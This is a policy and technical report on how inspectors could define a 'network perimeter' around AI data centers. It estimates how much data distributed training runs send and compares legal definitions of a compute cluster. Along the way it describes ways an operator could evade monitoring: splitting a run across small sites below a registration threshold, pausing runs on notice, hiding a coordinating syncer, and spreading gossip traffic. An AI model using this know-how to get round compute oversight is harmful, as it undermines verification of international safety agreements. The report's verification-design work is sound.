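# Defining the inspection perimeter of an AI site by its network links

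## What an inspection perimeter is and what crosses it at an AI data center

An inspection perimeter is the boundary around what inspectors may examine on a visit. In arms control it has usually been a line on the ground that follows walls, fences and gates. Such a line is awkward to draw for an AI data center, because the computation inside can extend over cables to machines elsewhere.

Suppose several states agree that no AI training run (the computation, often weeks long, that produces a model) may use more than 60,000 chips. Inspectors visit a data center and correctly count 50,000 chips inside the fence. But those chips are part of a run that uses 100,000. The other 50,000 are in a town 80 kilometers away, connected by a few strands of optical fiber. The inspectors have no authority to go there and may not know the second site exists, so they miss the violation.

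Companies already build this way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data centers in two states that share a dedicated fiber network so that they can work on one training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. Companies link sites because large training jobs outgrow the power and space of any single facility, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). These announcements contain few measurements. Meta's *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. It describes production training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs (the graphics chips that do most AI computation) across several buildings, whereas Meta's earlier Llama 3 model used 16,000 in one building. The signal delays it reports suggest that the buildings are no more than tens of kilometers apart, so the evidence for the 700-mile case still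 comes mostly from Microsoft's own statements.

Smaller customers can buy this arrangement too. WhiteFibre now sells a system that presents two data centers, 83 kilometers apart and joined by twelve strands of fiber, as one logical cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

### The perimeter in a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has detailed rules for drawing a perimeter when the two sides don't trust each other. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that a member state that suspects another of a violation may request a "challenge" inspection of any facility on the other's territory, declared or undeclared. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out the procedure, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the full text in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

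The requesting state supplies a site diagram with coordinates and marks a *requested perimeter* on it. This perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security enclosure. If it breaks these rules, the inspection team redraws it. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry into the country. Once the team has arrived, the inspected state has 24 hours to accept the requested perimeter as the *final perimeter* or propose an alternative.

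The alternative must contain the whole of the requested perimeter and should, as a rule, stay close to it. So the inspected state can push the inspectors' starting line outward, but it can't shrink the site. If the two sides still disagree, the state must bring the team to the alternative line within 36 hours of its arrival in the country, and talks can go on there for another 72 hours, after which the alternative becomes final by default. Together that makes 108 hours, which is also the deadline for giving the team access inside the requested perimeter. (A facility that the state has already declared gets simpler treatment: if the requested line lies within the declared one, the declared one is final.)

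Access is "managed", meaning the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors see. The inspected state may shroud sensitive equipment and log off computer systems. These measures protect some trade secrets at a chemical plant, but at a data center they could hide nearly everything of interest.

Four and a half days is long enough to empty a building, so monitoring of the exits begins well before the final perimeter is settled. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they begin what the treaty calls securing the site, which means identifying the vehicle exits, keeping traffic logs, and photographing and filming what comes out. They may also go, under escort, to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving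 there. They do all of this within a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. They may inspect departing vehicles on a managed basis, but not anyone or anything going in, or people and private passenger cars coming out. That exemption presumably matters little where the evidence is drums of chemicals or production equipment, which need a truck.

### When the thing that leaves is data

At a data center, the equivalent of a vehicle exit is a link, meaning a fiber or any other connection that carries data across the boundary. The equivalent of the gate log is a record of how much data passed over each link, when, and to which destination. The equivalent of the inspectors' right to look at other parts of the fence is a right to search for undeclared links.

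The analogy with chemical weapons inspections fails on speed, because data can leave a site much faster than trucks can. Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* reports a connection between two data centers 300 kilometers apart that carries 57.6 terabits per second on a single pair of fibers. A one-terabyte model file (eight terabits) would cross it in about 0.14 seconds. Under the chemical weapons rules, a full day can pass between the notice to the inspected state and the first entry in the exit log. That delay may be tolerable for trucks, but a data log that starts on the day of the visit would miss anything sent earlier. An operator (the company or state body that runs the data center) could also pause a run when notice arrives, leaving little to record afterward. Monitoring would therefore have to run continuously, including in the months between visits.

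Inspectors don't check incoming vehicles under the treaty, but at an AI data center they need to monitor network traffic in both directions, because two halves of a training run depend on each other's results.

Exit monitoring does little to preserve evidence at a data center. Transmitting a file leaves the original in place, whereas a truck takes the evidence with it, and an operator can delete a file without sending anything through the perimeter. Inspectors can mainly use exit monitoring to learn what the site is connected to, and therefore whether the machines in front of them are the whole system or only part of it.

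Earlier proposals for AI inspections mostly adopted the physical perimeter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data center inspections among ten ways to check an agreement, and includes the size of the data center as one thing to assess. One weakness it lists for satellite imagery and other remote methods is that computing power can be spread over several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes continuous monitoring of perimeters and gates, borrowed from the START nuclear treaty, to keep chips from leaving unnoticed, and rates it as highly feasible within two years. It mentions joint monitoring of network traffic in one sentence, as something that may be desirable but is out of scope.

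### Chips, pods and cables

An *accelerator* is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Operators group accelerators into *pods*, often dozens to thousands of chips with very fast links between them. One current product is a rack of 72 GPUs. Google used groups of 4,096 TPUs for its first Gemini models and connected those groups within and across data centers, according to *Multicluster training*.

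*Internal traffic*, which engineers call "east-west", passes between machines inside one data center. *External traffic*, or "north-south", passes between the data center and the outside world. A connection between two data centers of the same company is harder to classify, because the company may well regard it as part of its internal network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which presents a design for a monitoring device at the edge of a data center, counts traffic to the operator's other facilities as external. This is clearly the right convention for inspectors, because otherwise the link in the opening example would fall outside the inspection perimeter.

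Most of a training run's traffic stays well inside the perimeter. Li and colleagues report that in Meta's multi-building jobs, 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings and the rest stays within them.

The physical medium is nearly always optical fiber, a thin strand of glass that is typically used in pairs, with one strand for each direction. One fiber can carry many *wavelengths*, colors of light that each carry a separate stream of data. How much a fiber carries depends heavily on the equipment at its two ends, so upgrading that equipment can greatly increase the fiber's capacity. An operator can own fiber, lease single wavelengths from a telecommunications carrier, or lease *dark fiber*, which is installed glass without transmitting equipment, and attach its own equipment. WhiteFibre's twelve strands are dark fiber belonging to the carrier Zayo. Microsoft laid some new fiber for its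 AI network and repurposed other cables it had acquired years before, so a link that matters to inspectors may be older than the data center it serves.

### Why training needs the link and answering users does not

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts one batch of examples at a time. The computer runs each batch through the model, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and applies these changes. The list of changes is called the gradient.

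To go faster, an operator runs many copies of the model at once and gives each a different slice of the data. Each of K copies calculates its own gradient, g₁ to g_K. The copies then exchange these, and all of them apply the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because every copy makes the same change, they all remain identical, and the result is one model that has learned from all the data. Without the exchange the copies would drift apart, and the operator would end up with K different models, each trained on a fraction of the data. The exchange is also urgent, at least in the ordinary form of training. If any part of it is slow, Microsoft notes, the other GPUs sit idle until it finishes.

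Besides splitting the data, engineers can split single layers of the model among chips or put successive layers on different chips. Li and colleagues explain that Meta keeps the most demanding exchanges within one zone of a building and runs exchanges between successive layers across zones. Only the exchanges from splitting the data run between buildings, because they cope best with limited capacity and long delays. The traffic between Meta's buildings is therefore mostly gradients and weights. For models that contain many specialized sub-networks ("experts"), however, Li and colleagues find that it can be better to place successive layers in different buildings, in which case intermediate results cross instead. So inspectors can't rely on a single traffic signature. They also can't expect a constant stream, because low-communication training methods synchronize the sites only occasionally.

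Unlike training, answering users' requests, called *inference*, doesn't change the weights. Each copy of the model answers requests on its own, so copies at different sites don't need to share their intermediate results. (One copy of a large model may occupy many chips that exchange data at great speed, but that traffic stays inside the pod.) The requests and answers are small. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, the word fragment in which a model writes. Their extreme case is a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, which comes to roughly 640 gigabits per second, about a ninetieth of what Deaton's single fiber pair carries. Images and video would raise the figure. Still, a site that only serves text to users has little obvious need for the very large connection to another data center that a site holding half of a conventional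 training run requires.

The division isn't exact. Microsoft counts reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as parts of training, but in both, copies of a model produce answers much as they would for users, except that the answers go into a training run.

### Drawing the boundary at the links

If a site's network links determine what it is part of, inspectors can use those links as the boundary. This *network perimeter* consists of every link that carries data into or out of the site. Inspectors account for each link, monitor its traffic, and follow any link that joins two parts of one training run to the building at the other end, however far away. The idea goes back to July 2025, when *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposed a "digital perimeter", a physical or digital barrier, or a mix of both, that no data can cross in either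 direction unnoticed. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues built on this with a design in which taps on every outside link compute hashes (short fingerprints of the data) so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic.

Harack and colleagues described four ways to enclose a single data center. The first is an air gap, with no outside connection. Encrypted files arrive by physical delivery, and the keys travel separately. The second is to record fingerprints of all traffic at the edge, and if necessary around each pod as well, so that a hidden transfer would have to get past two layers of recording. In the third, gateways use keys from both the operator and the inspectors to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither can read it alone. The fourth combines recording with this double encryption. Recording is the measure that matters for a training run split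 between sites. An air gap would end such a run, and double encryption would probably stall it because the inspectors would have to release a key for every update.

The report assumes the worst case, that training split across several distant data centers will work with minimal losses, and concludes that small data centers need the same rules as large ones. Treating linked buildings as one site goes further, and the perimeter must do more than the report required. Even for a simpler perimeter, the report warns that inspectors who can examine all the data passing in and out won't know its full meaning, and that a digital perimeter alone can't guard against every reasonable attempt to get around it.

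A network perimeter works only if inspectors can find every link. All four of Harack and colleagues' versions assume that someone has already verified that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate. Cankaya and colleagues also say that their whole architecture depends on there being no other path out of the facility, and they leave both physical monitoring and undeclared computing power to others. The second town in the opening example is a case of undeclared computing power. Inspectors are helped by the fact that a link is physical and has to enter the building somewhere. Harack and colleagues point out that this also gives an honest operator a way to demonstrate that a building has no other connection.

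Even if inspectors have found every link, the traffic may not reveal a distributed run. Operators generally encrypt what they send between facilities, so inspectors at the boundary can observe volume, timing and destination, but not content unless the operator allows some form of checking. A conventional split run should stand out by volume alone. The harder cases are a run that synchronizes rarely and a pair of sites that have ordinary reasons, such as backups, to exchange a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues don't settle these cases because they designed their system for the traffic of customers using a model, which looks quite different.

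## How much data a training run split between sites must send

Sites that train one model together must exchange enough data to keep their copies of it in agreement. The required data rate depends on a few quantities, most of which the operator chooses, and can range from more than a terabit per second down to roughly the speed of a fast household connection.

### The average rate

Suppose each of two sites holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The model has N parameters (another word for weights), and an exchange involves one value for each of them. If a value takes up b bytes, each site sends 8·N·b bits per exchange. The sites exchange once every H training steps and a step lasts t seconds, so H·t seconds pass between exchanges. The average rate in each direction is then

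R = 8·N·b / (H·t) bits per second.

In ordinary training, the sites exchange one value per parameter after every step (H = 1), typically at 2 bytes per value. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and steps of 10 seconds, that is 8 × 671 billion × 2 / 10, or about 1.07 terabits per second each way for as long as the run lasts. A fiber pair like the one Deaton describes could carry more than fifty such streams, so fiber capacity would not be an obstacle. But the rate is well above the 640 gigabits per second in Cankaya and colleagues' extreme case of 200,000 GPUs serving text.

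If the same two sites exchange data only every 100 steps and compress each value to 4 bits (half a byte), the rate falls by a factor of 400, to 2.7 gigabits per second.

R is an average, and the peak rate can be much higher. In the second case, each site sends 336 gigabytes about every 17 minutes. If training stops during the transfer, the operator will want to finish it quickly, and finishing in one minute takes 45 gigabits per second. The link is then idle until the next exchange.

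Inspectors probably won't know the step time, but they can replace it with something they can count. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. A site that performs C useful operations per second and processes B tokens per step therefore needs t = 6·N·B/C seconds. Putting this into the formula gives

R = 8·b·C / (6·H·B),

and the size of the model has dropped out. Take a site with 50,000 accelerators, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, which processes 30 million tokens per step. At H = 1 and 2 bytes it would send about 1.8 terabits per second. At H = 100 and 4 bits it would send about 4.4 gigabits. So a large site has to send more than a small one, unless the operator also enlarges the batch or synchronizes less often. For models made of many "experts" the rate is higher still, because each token passes through only some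 of the experts while the sites have to exchange values for all of them.

The formula covers runs that split the data between sites. If the operator puts successive layers of the model at different sites, the sites exchange intermediate results instead, and the volume depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model. With 16 million tokens per 10-second step, a width of 8,192 values and 2 bytes per value, about 210 gigabits per second would pass each way. That is less than the terabit per second above, but synchronizing less often doesn't reduce it, because neither site can complete its part of a step without the other.

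### More than two sites

With more sites, the rate also depends on which sites send data to which. The table gives the traffic per exchange for D sites, as a multiple of one site's update.

| Exchange pattern | Each site sends | Each site receives |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites, directly | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of D sites | 2(D − 1)/D | 2(D − 1)/D |
| Central server | 1 | 1 |
| Shared storage, each site fetches all other updates | 1 | D − 1 |
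| "Gossip" with q partners, sending a fraction δ of the values | q·δ | q·δ |

In a ring, each of the D sites cuts its update into D pieces. The pieces go around the ring once to be added up and once more to distribute the totals. The traffic per site grows very little as sites are added. With eight sites, each sends 1.75 times the size of the update, and with any number of sites, each sends at most twice its size. For the 671-billion-parameter model at H = 1, eight sites would each send about 1.9 terabits per second.

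With a central server, each training site sends and receives one update no matter how many sites there are, while the server receives D updates and sends out D copies of the result. The shared-storage pattern suits compressed updates that can't easily be added together as they pass around a ring, but each site's incoming traffic grows with every site that joins. Two sites running at the same R can therefore have quite different traffic at the perimeter.

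### Training with few exchanges

When H is 100, the sites skip 99 of every 100 exchanges. Copies that train separately drift apart, so the sites need a way to combine them that keeps most of what each has learned. The best-known family of methods for this is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One round goes as follows.

1. *Local steps.* All M sites start from the same weights θ. Each trains on its own data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and ends up with its own weights, θ₁ to θ_M.
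2. *Pseudo-gradient.* Each site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The result sums up H steps of learning in one list of N values. Researchers call it a pseudo-gradient because the next steps treat it like a gradient.
3. *Averaging.* The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and compute the mean, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M. Apart from some coordination messages, this is the only step that uses the link between sites.
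4. *Outer update.* Each site updates a running memory of past changes, v ← βv + Δ, and sets the shared weights to θ − α(Δ + βv), where α sets the size of the step and β how long the memory lasts. Every site does the same arithmetic, so all begin the next round with identical weights.

Without the memory, and with α = 1, the outer update simply averages the models, which works noticeably worse. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 512-million-parameter model trained with DiLoCo reached a final loss (prediction error, lower is better) of 2.76 with the memory and 2.87 without it.

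The basic method cuts the average rate by a factor of H but leaves the peak unchanged, since the whole update is still sent at once. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) lowered the peak by dividing the model into fragments that are sent at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, one is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and each value sent takes 4 bits. In their simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, keeping the accelerators busy 95% of the time required 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively, for ordinary training. Their actual training runs used two copies of models with up to 4 billion parameters.

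Training can also become unstable if it continues during the exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) rebuilt this part of the method without dividing the model into fragments and tested it at 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another, and the paper concluded that the fragments are crucial for stability. An operator who wants to keep training during exchanges therefore seems to need fragments. Because fragments also spread out the traffic, inspectors would then see a fairly even stream rather than bursts.

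### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that lets sites train at different paces. Each "learner", a group of accelerators with its own copy of the model, trains without waiting for the others. It sends fragments of its weights to a central "syncer", which combines the fragments from whichever learners are ready and sends back the result. The team divided the model into 24 fragments and used H = 24, so each learner sends one fragment and receives one at every step.

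The syncer, which coordinates a training run split between sites, runs on ordinary processors. It can therefore be in a building with no accelerators, where inspectors who only counted AI chips would miss it.

The team simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model needs to keep its accelerators busy 95% of the time. All figures are in gigabits per second.

| Step time and number of data centers | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
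|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second, 2 data centers | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 5 seconds, 2 data centers | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 1 second, 8 data centers | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 5 seconds, 8 data centers | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The ratios between the rows roughly match the formulas. Steps five times as long need about a fifth of the bandwidth, and going from two sites to eight multiplies it by 1.75. But the absolute numbers for Decoupled DiLoCo look low. With 5 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, H = 24 and 1-second steps, the formula gives 3.3 gigabits per second for two sites, against 1.9 in the table. A possible reason is that the simulator times each fragment as if it had the link to itself, although two are on the link at any time. The formula's figure seems safer for judging a real link.

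Decoupled DiLoCo also reports a real training run of a 12-billion-parameter model, with eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as the same method inside one data center, whereas ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since an operator planning a large ordinary run would reserve bandwidth in advance. It gives no bandwidth or step time for the run. If the steps took 5 seconds and H was again 24, the formula gives 1.6 gigabits per second for a direct exchange and 2.8 for a ring of eight.

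The resulting models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. At 9 billion parameters, they averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. On a smaller model, compressing the exchanged values from 16 to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

The method is mainly meant to make training reliable, and low traffic is a by-product. When the team simulated 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could drop failed chips and continue. Operators therefore have reasons other than hiding a run to adopt low-communication training, and inspectors may encounter it even where the links are fast.

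The traffic needed to bring in a learner that joins late or restarts after a long failure is harder to shrink. The learner needs the current weights and optimizer state, which together are three times the size of the model. The team allows one synchronization cycle for this transfer. For the 671-billion-parameter example at 2 bytes per parameter, that is about 4 terabytes in 1,000 seconds, or 32 gigabits per second, twelve times the steady rate of the 4-bit run. An operator could accept a slower start, or perhaps carry the first copy in by hand, but adding a site over the network requires a large transfer that the operator would have to explain.

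### Sending only the largest changes

Compression can go well below 4 bits per parameter if a site sends only some of the values. In SparseLoCo, a method from Sarfi and colleagues, each site divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the largest few in each block, rounded to 2 bits. The site keeps everything it didn't send and adds it, slightly reduced, to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Small changes in a consistent direction therefore add up until they are large enough to send. This memory of unsent changes also replaces the outer update's memory, and it helps explain why 2 bits work here but not in Decoupled DiLoCo.

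With eight copies of the 512-million-parameter model, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and sent 1.02 gigabytes at each of 2,445 steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 and sent 17 megabytes at each of 163 exchanges, almost 900 times less data in total.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used the method on a far larger scale, to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with up to 20 contributing to any one round, and each had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, the GPUs trained locally for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then exchanged data for 70 seconds, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size.

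Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Llama 2 70B scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different data, but it shows that the method can produce a working model of this size.

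Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146-fold compared with sending every value, but they don't say how large an uncompressed value is. Their settings imply 32 bits. Each site sends 64 of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each (2 for the value and 12 for its position in the block). That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 146 times less than 32 bits but only 73 times less than the 16 bits that ordinary training often sends.

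This changes the result by a factor of two when one applies the figure elsewhere. Suppose the 671-billion-parameter run used this compression with H = 100. Dividing the 1.07 terabits per second by 100 and then by 146 gives about 74 megabits per second, but this would be right only if the 146-fold saving were measured from 16-bit values. The actual settings give about 147 megabits per second.

Even the figure of 147 megabits per second is only an illustration, because it combines results from different experiments, and nobody in the work described here trained a model of this size with this combination. Sarfi and colleagues also found that the best share of values to send rises with H. With H = 50 and eight copies, sending 1.56% of the values, the share used for Covenant-72B, gave a loss of 2.89, while sending 6.25% gave 2.79. Sending 6.25% would raise the illustrative figure to about 590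 megabits per second. Exchanging less often also increased the loss, since the best loss at H = 15 was about 2.70.

Each site receives more data than it sends when it downloads updates from many contributors. Covenant-72B used the shared-storage pattern, with participants uploading their updates to a commercial cloud service and everyone downloading the selected updates from there. The run's settings imply that each update was about 2 gigabytes, so a participant sent about 13 megabits per second on average and, with 20 contributors, received about 240. In the 671-billion-parameter illustration with 20 sites, each site would send 147 megabits per second and receive 2.8 gigabits per second, slightly more than in the two-site run with 4-bit values. This kind of compression saves the most when there are few sites, because incoming traffic grows with the number of contributors.

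The reported total exchange time of 70 seconds doesn't fit these figures. Lidin and colleagues assume at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. At those speeds, a 2-gigabyte update would take about 145 seconds to upload, and the other 19 updates would take about 10 minutes to download. Either the actual connections were faster or the updates were smaller than the settings imply. The run is good evidence that a model of this size can be trained over the internet, but weaker evidence about how little bandwidth that takes.

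Newer work on sparse exchange aims to support more copies rather than to minimize traffic. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) replaced the exchange among all copies with gossip, in which each copy sends a small share of its weights to a few partners that change from round to round. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model as eight copies, each sending 6.25% of its values to each of four partners. Each copy therefore sent the equivalent of a quarter of the model per round, against 1.75 times the model for an ordinary ring, and the loss was almost the same (2.368 against 2.362). With a small model, going from 8 to 128 simulated copies raised the loss by only 1.3%.

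SPICE, however, exchanges data after every step. Scaled to 671 billion parameters and 10-second steps, with 2 bytes for each value and 1.5 bytes for its position, it would send about 470 gigabits per second. A bigger problem for inspectors is that a site has no fixed partner to exchange data with. The run would appear as moderate traffic to many places, so inspectors who followed only the busiest link would find only part of it.

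### What a slow link costs the operator

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator to estimate how much low-communication training loses over ordinary internet connections. The simulated developer tries to avoid a rule that clusters above a certain size must register, so it keeps each site just below the limit, at the equivalent of 16 H100 GPUs. The standard case allows 100 megabits per second per site, a delay of 100 milliseconds and up to 740 days of training. These sites are far smaller than a data center of 50,000 accelerators, so the results are mainly relevant to how far an operator could scatter a run.

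The simulator multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The first term is the loss from synchronizing rarely. Rahman models the fraction of computation kept as 1 − a·log₁₀(H), where a shrinks as models grow. For 250 billion parameters at H = 50, the loss is about 9%. Compression loses another 1%, assuming the 150-fold saving from Covenant-72B, whose baseline is uncertain. The third term is the loss from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. It is usually the largest loss, and leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation. The last term applies only when the developer also spreads the layers of one copy over several sites.

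The table shows the cheapest hardware that reaches the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers at 10²⁵ operations.

| Link per site | Sites | Efficiency η | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | 0.42 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | 0.15 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | 0.54 | $19 million |
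| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | 0.82 | $13 million |

Cutting bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second multiplies the cost by about 2.4, which a determined state or company could easily afford. The multiple is 9 at 30 megabits and more than 200 at 10 megabits. The efficiency factor is higher at 10 megabits than at 100, so the extra cost must come from waiting, with each site completing only about a hundredth as many operations over the run as a site with the faster link. In this model, a bandwidth limit deters the developer only if it is extremely tight. Rahman considers such limits impractical and traffic monitoring likely ineffective against small sites.

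The hardware would also produce a worse model than the total number of training operations suggests. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. Correcting for this, Rahman estimates that the 100-megabit run is equivalent to 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations spent training a model of the ideal size. The correction may be too large, since developers often choose to train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

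These results extrapolate beyond what people have tested. Rahman fitted the efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and extends them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. As of May 2026, the largest published run of the DiLoCo type was Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the target in the table. The estimates become more speculative as the links get slower. The 1-gigabit case uses 16 copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, which is within the tested number of copies and not much larger than Covenant-72B. The 100-megabit case has 34 copies and 160 billion parameters. The 10-megabit case has 1,541 copies, and its estimate is little more than a guess.

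Some assumptions favor the developer. The simulator supplies unlimited good training text, ignores late or failed sites, and lets the run continue for two years, even though that gives inspectors and informants time to find it. Other assumptions work against the developer. For example, Rahman generally assumes that performance gets worse beyond the tested sizes. The solid conclusion seems to be that 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second is enough to join small sites into a run of regulated size, at a price of tens of millions of dollars.

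### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating attempts takes a lot of computation but no exchange of gradients, so an operator can generate them at one site and update the weights at another. Rahman notes that reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining.

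Two very different streams then cross the perimeter. The updating site sends out new weights, so that the generating sites don't keep practicing with an outdated model. The generating sites send back their attempts, as text with some numbers attached. If the updating site refreshes the weights every u seconds, and a generating site produces G tokens per second at c bytes each, the rates are

weights: 8·N·b / u  attempts: 8·G·c.

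If the 671-billion-parameter model is sent at 1 byte per weight and refreshed every 10 minutes, each generating site receives an average of 8.9 gigabits per second. A site with 1,000 accelerators, each producing 1,000 tokens per second, would return only 64 megabits per second, about 140 times less than it receives. This assumes 8 bytes per token, half for the token and half for the probability the model gave it. These values are assumptions, but the site would still receive more than it sends under quite different ones. A site ten times as large would return only 640 megabits per second.

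The operator can reduce the larger stream by refreshing the weights less often. One refresh per hour lowers it to 1.5 gigabits per second, but the attempts then come from an older version of the model. If there are several generating sites, the updating site has to send the weights to each one, unless the generating sites pass them on to one another.

Because the traffic is unbalanced, this phase looks more like a company delivering new versions of a model to a site that serves users than like pretraining, where two sites that share the work equally send each other about the same amount. Unlike an ordinary serving site, though, this one receives a new version every few minutes or hours and sends text back in bulk.

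An operator could also have both sites generate attempts and update weights. The sites would then exchange gradients, so the first formula applies again, but each step takes much longer than in pretraining because most of the time goes into generating. With a 10-minute step, exchanging all the gradients as 2-byte values after every step would take 18 gigabits per second, about a sixtieth of the pretraining rate. Sending 4-bit values every 10 steps (H = 10) would reduce this to about 450 megabits per second, although the DiLoCo experiments above tested such infrequent exchange only in pretraining.

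## Deciding which buildings count as one site

Inspectors can't list the links that leave a site until they know which buildings belong to it. In the opening example, they count 50,000 accelerators if the fiber to the second town crosses the perimeter, and 100,000 if it lies inside.

One way to decide which buildings count as one site is to choose a capacity threshold T and ignore every network link with a capacity of T or less. Buildings that are still connected, directly or through other buildings, form one site. Lowering T can merge sites but never splits one.

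### Existing definitions

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) adopted a version of this rule. It required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them. But because the machines had to be in one data center, the order could not treat two linked data centers as one cluster.

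The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), dropped the single-location condition and raised the link threshold to 300 gigabits per second, without explaining either change. Some later accounts also give 300 for the order, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) lists the order's lower figure alongside the proposal's. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the proposal.

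Dropping the location condition changes the result in the opening example. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, performs at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, so 50,000 of them reach 9.9 × 10¹⁹, just under the limit. Neither of the two sites would have been reportable under the order, but under the proposal they would have counted as one cluster with nearly twice the limit, provided the link between them was fast enough. Even then, they might not have counted as one cluster, because the proposal uses the term "data center networking" without defining it, and an operator could argue that 80 kilometers of leased fiber doesn't qualify.

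*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter definition. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and place every "covered chip cluster" under monitoring. A cluster is covered if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in computing power or in accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their host machines totals more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together.

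| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of location | Machines must be in one data center | None | Chips in one place always count together |
| Link threshold | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s, summed between hosts |
| Joint work on a task | Not considered | Not considered | Sufficient by itself |
| Size of a covered cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 16 H100s in computing power or memory |

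The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty and Rahman's simulator also originated, explains the 25-gigabit figure in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A 25-gigabit connection is slower than those inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers, so ordinary people wouldn't exceed the limit by accident. The limit of 16 H100s follows similar reasoning. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that a set that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

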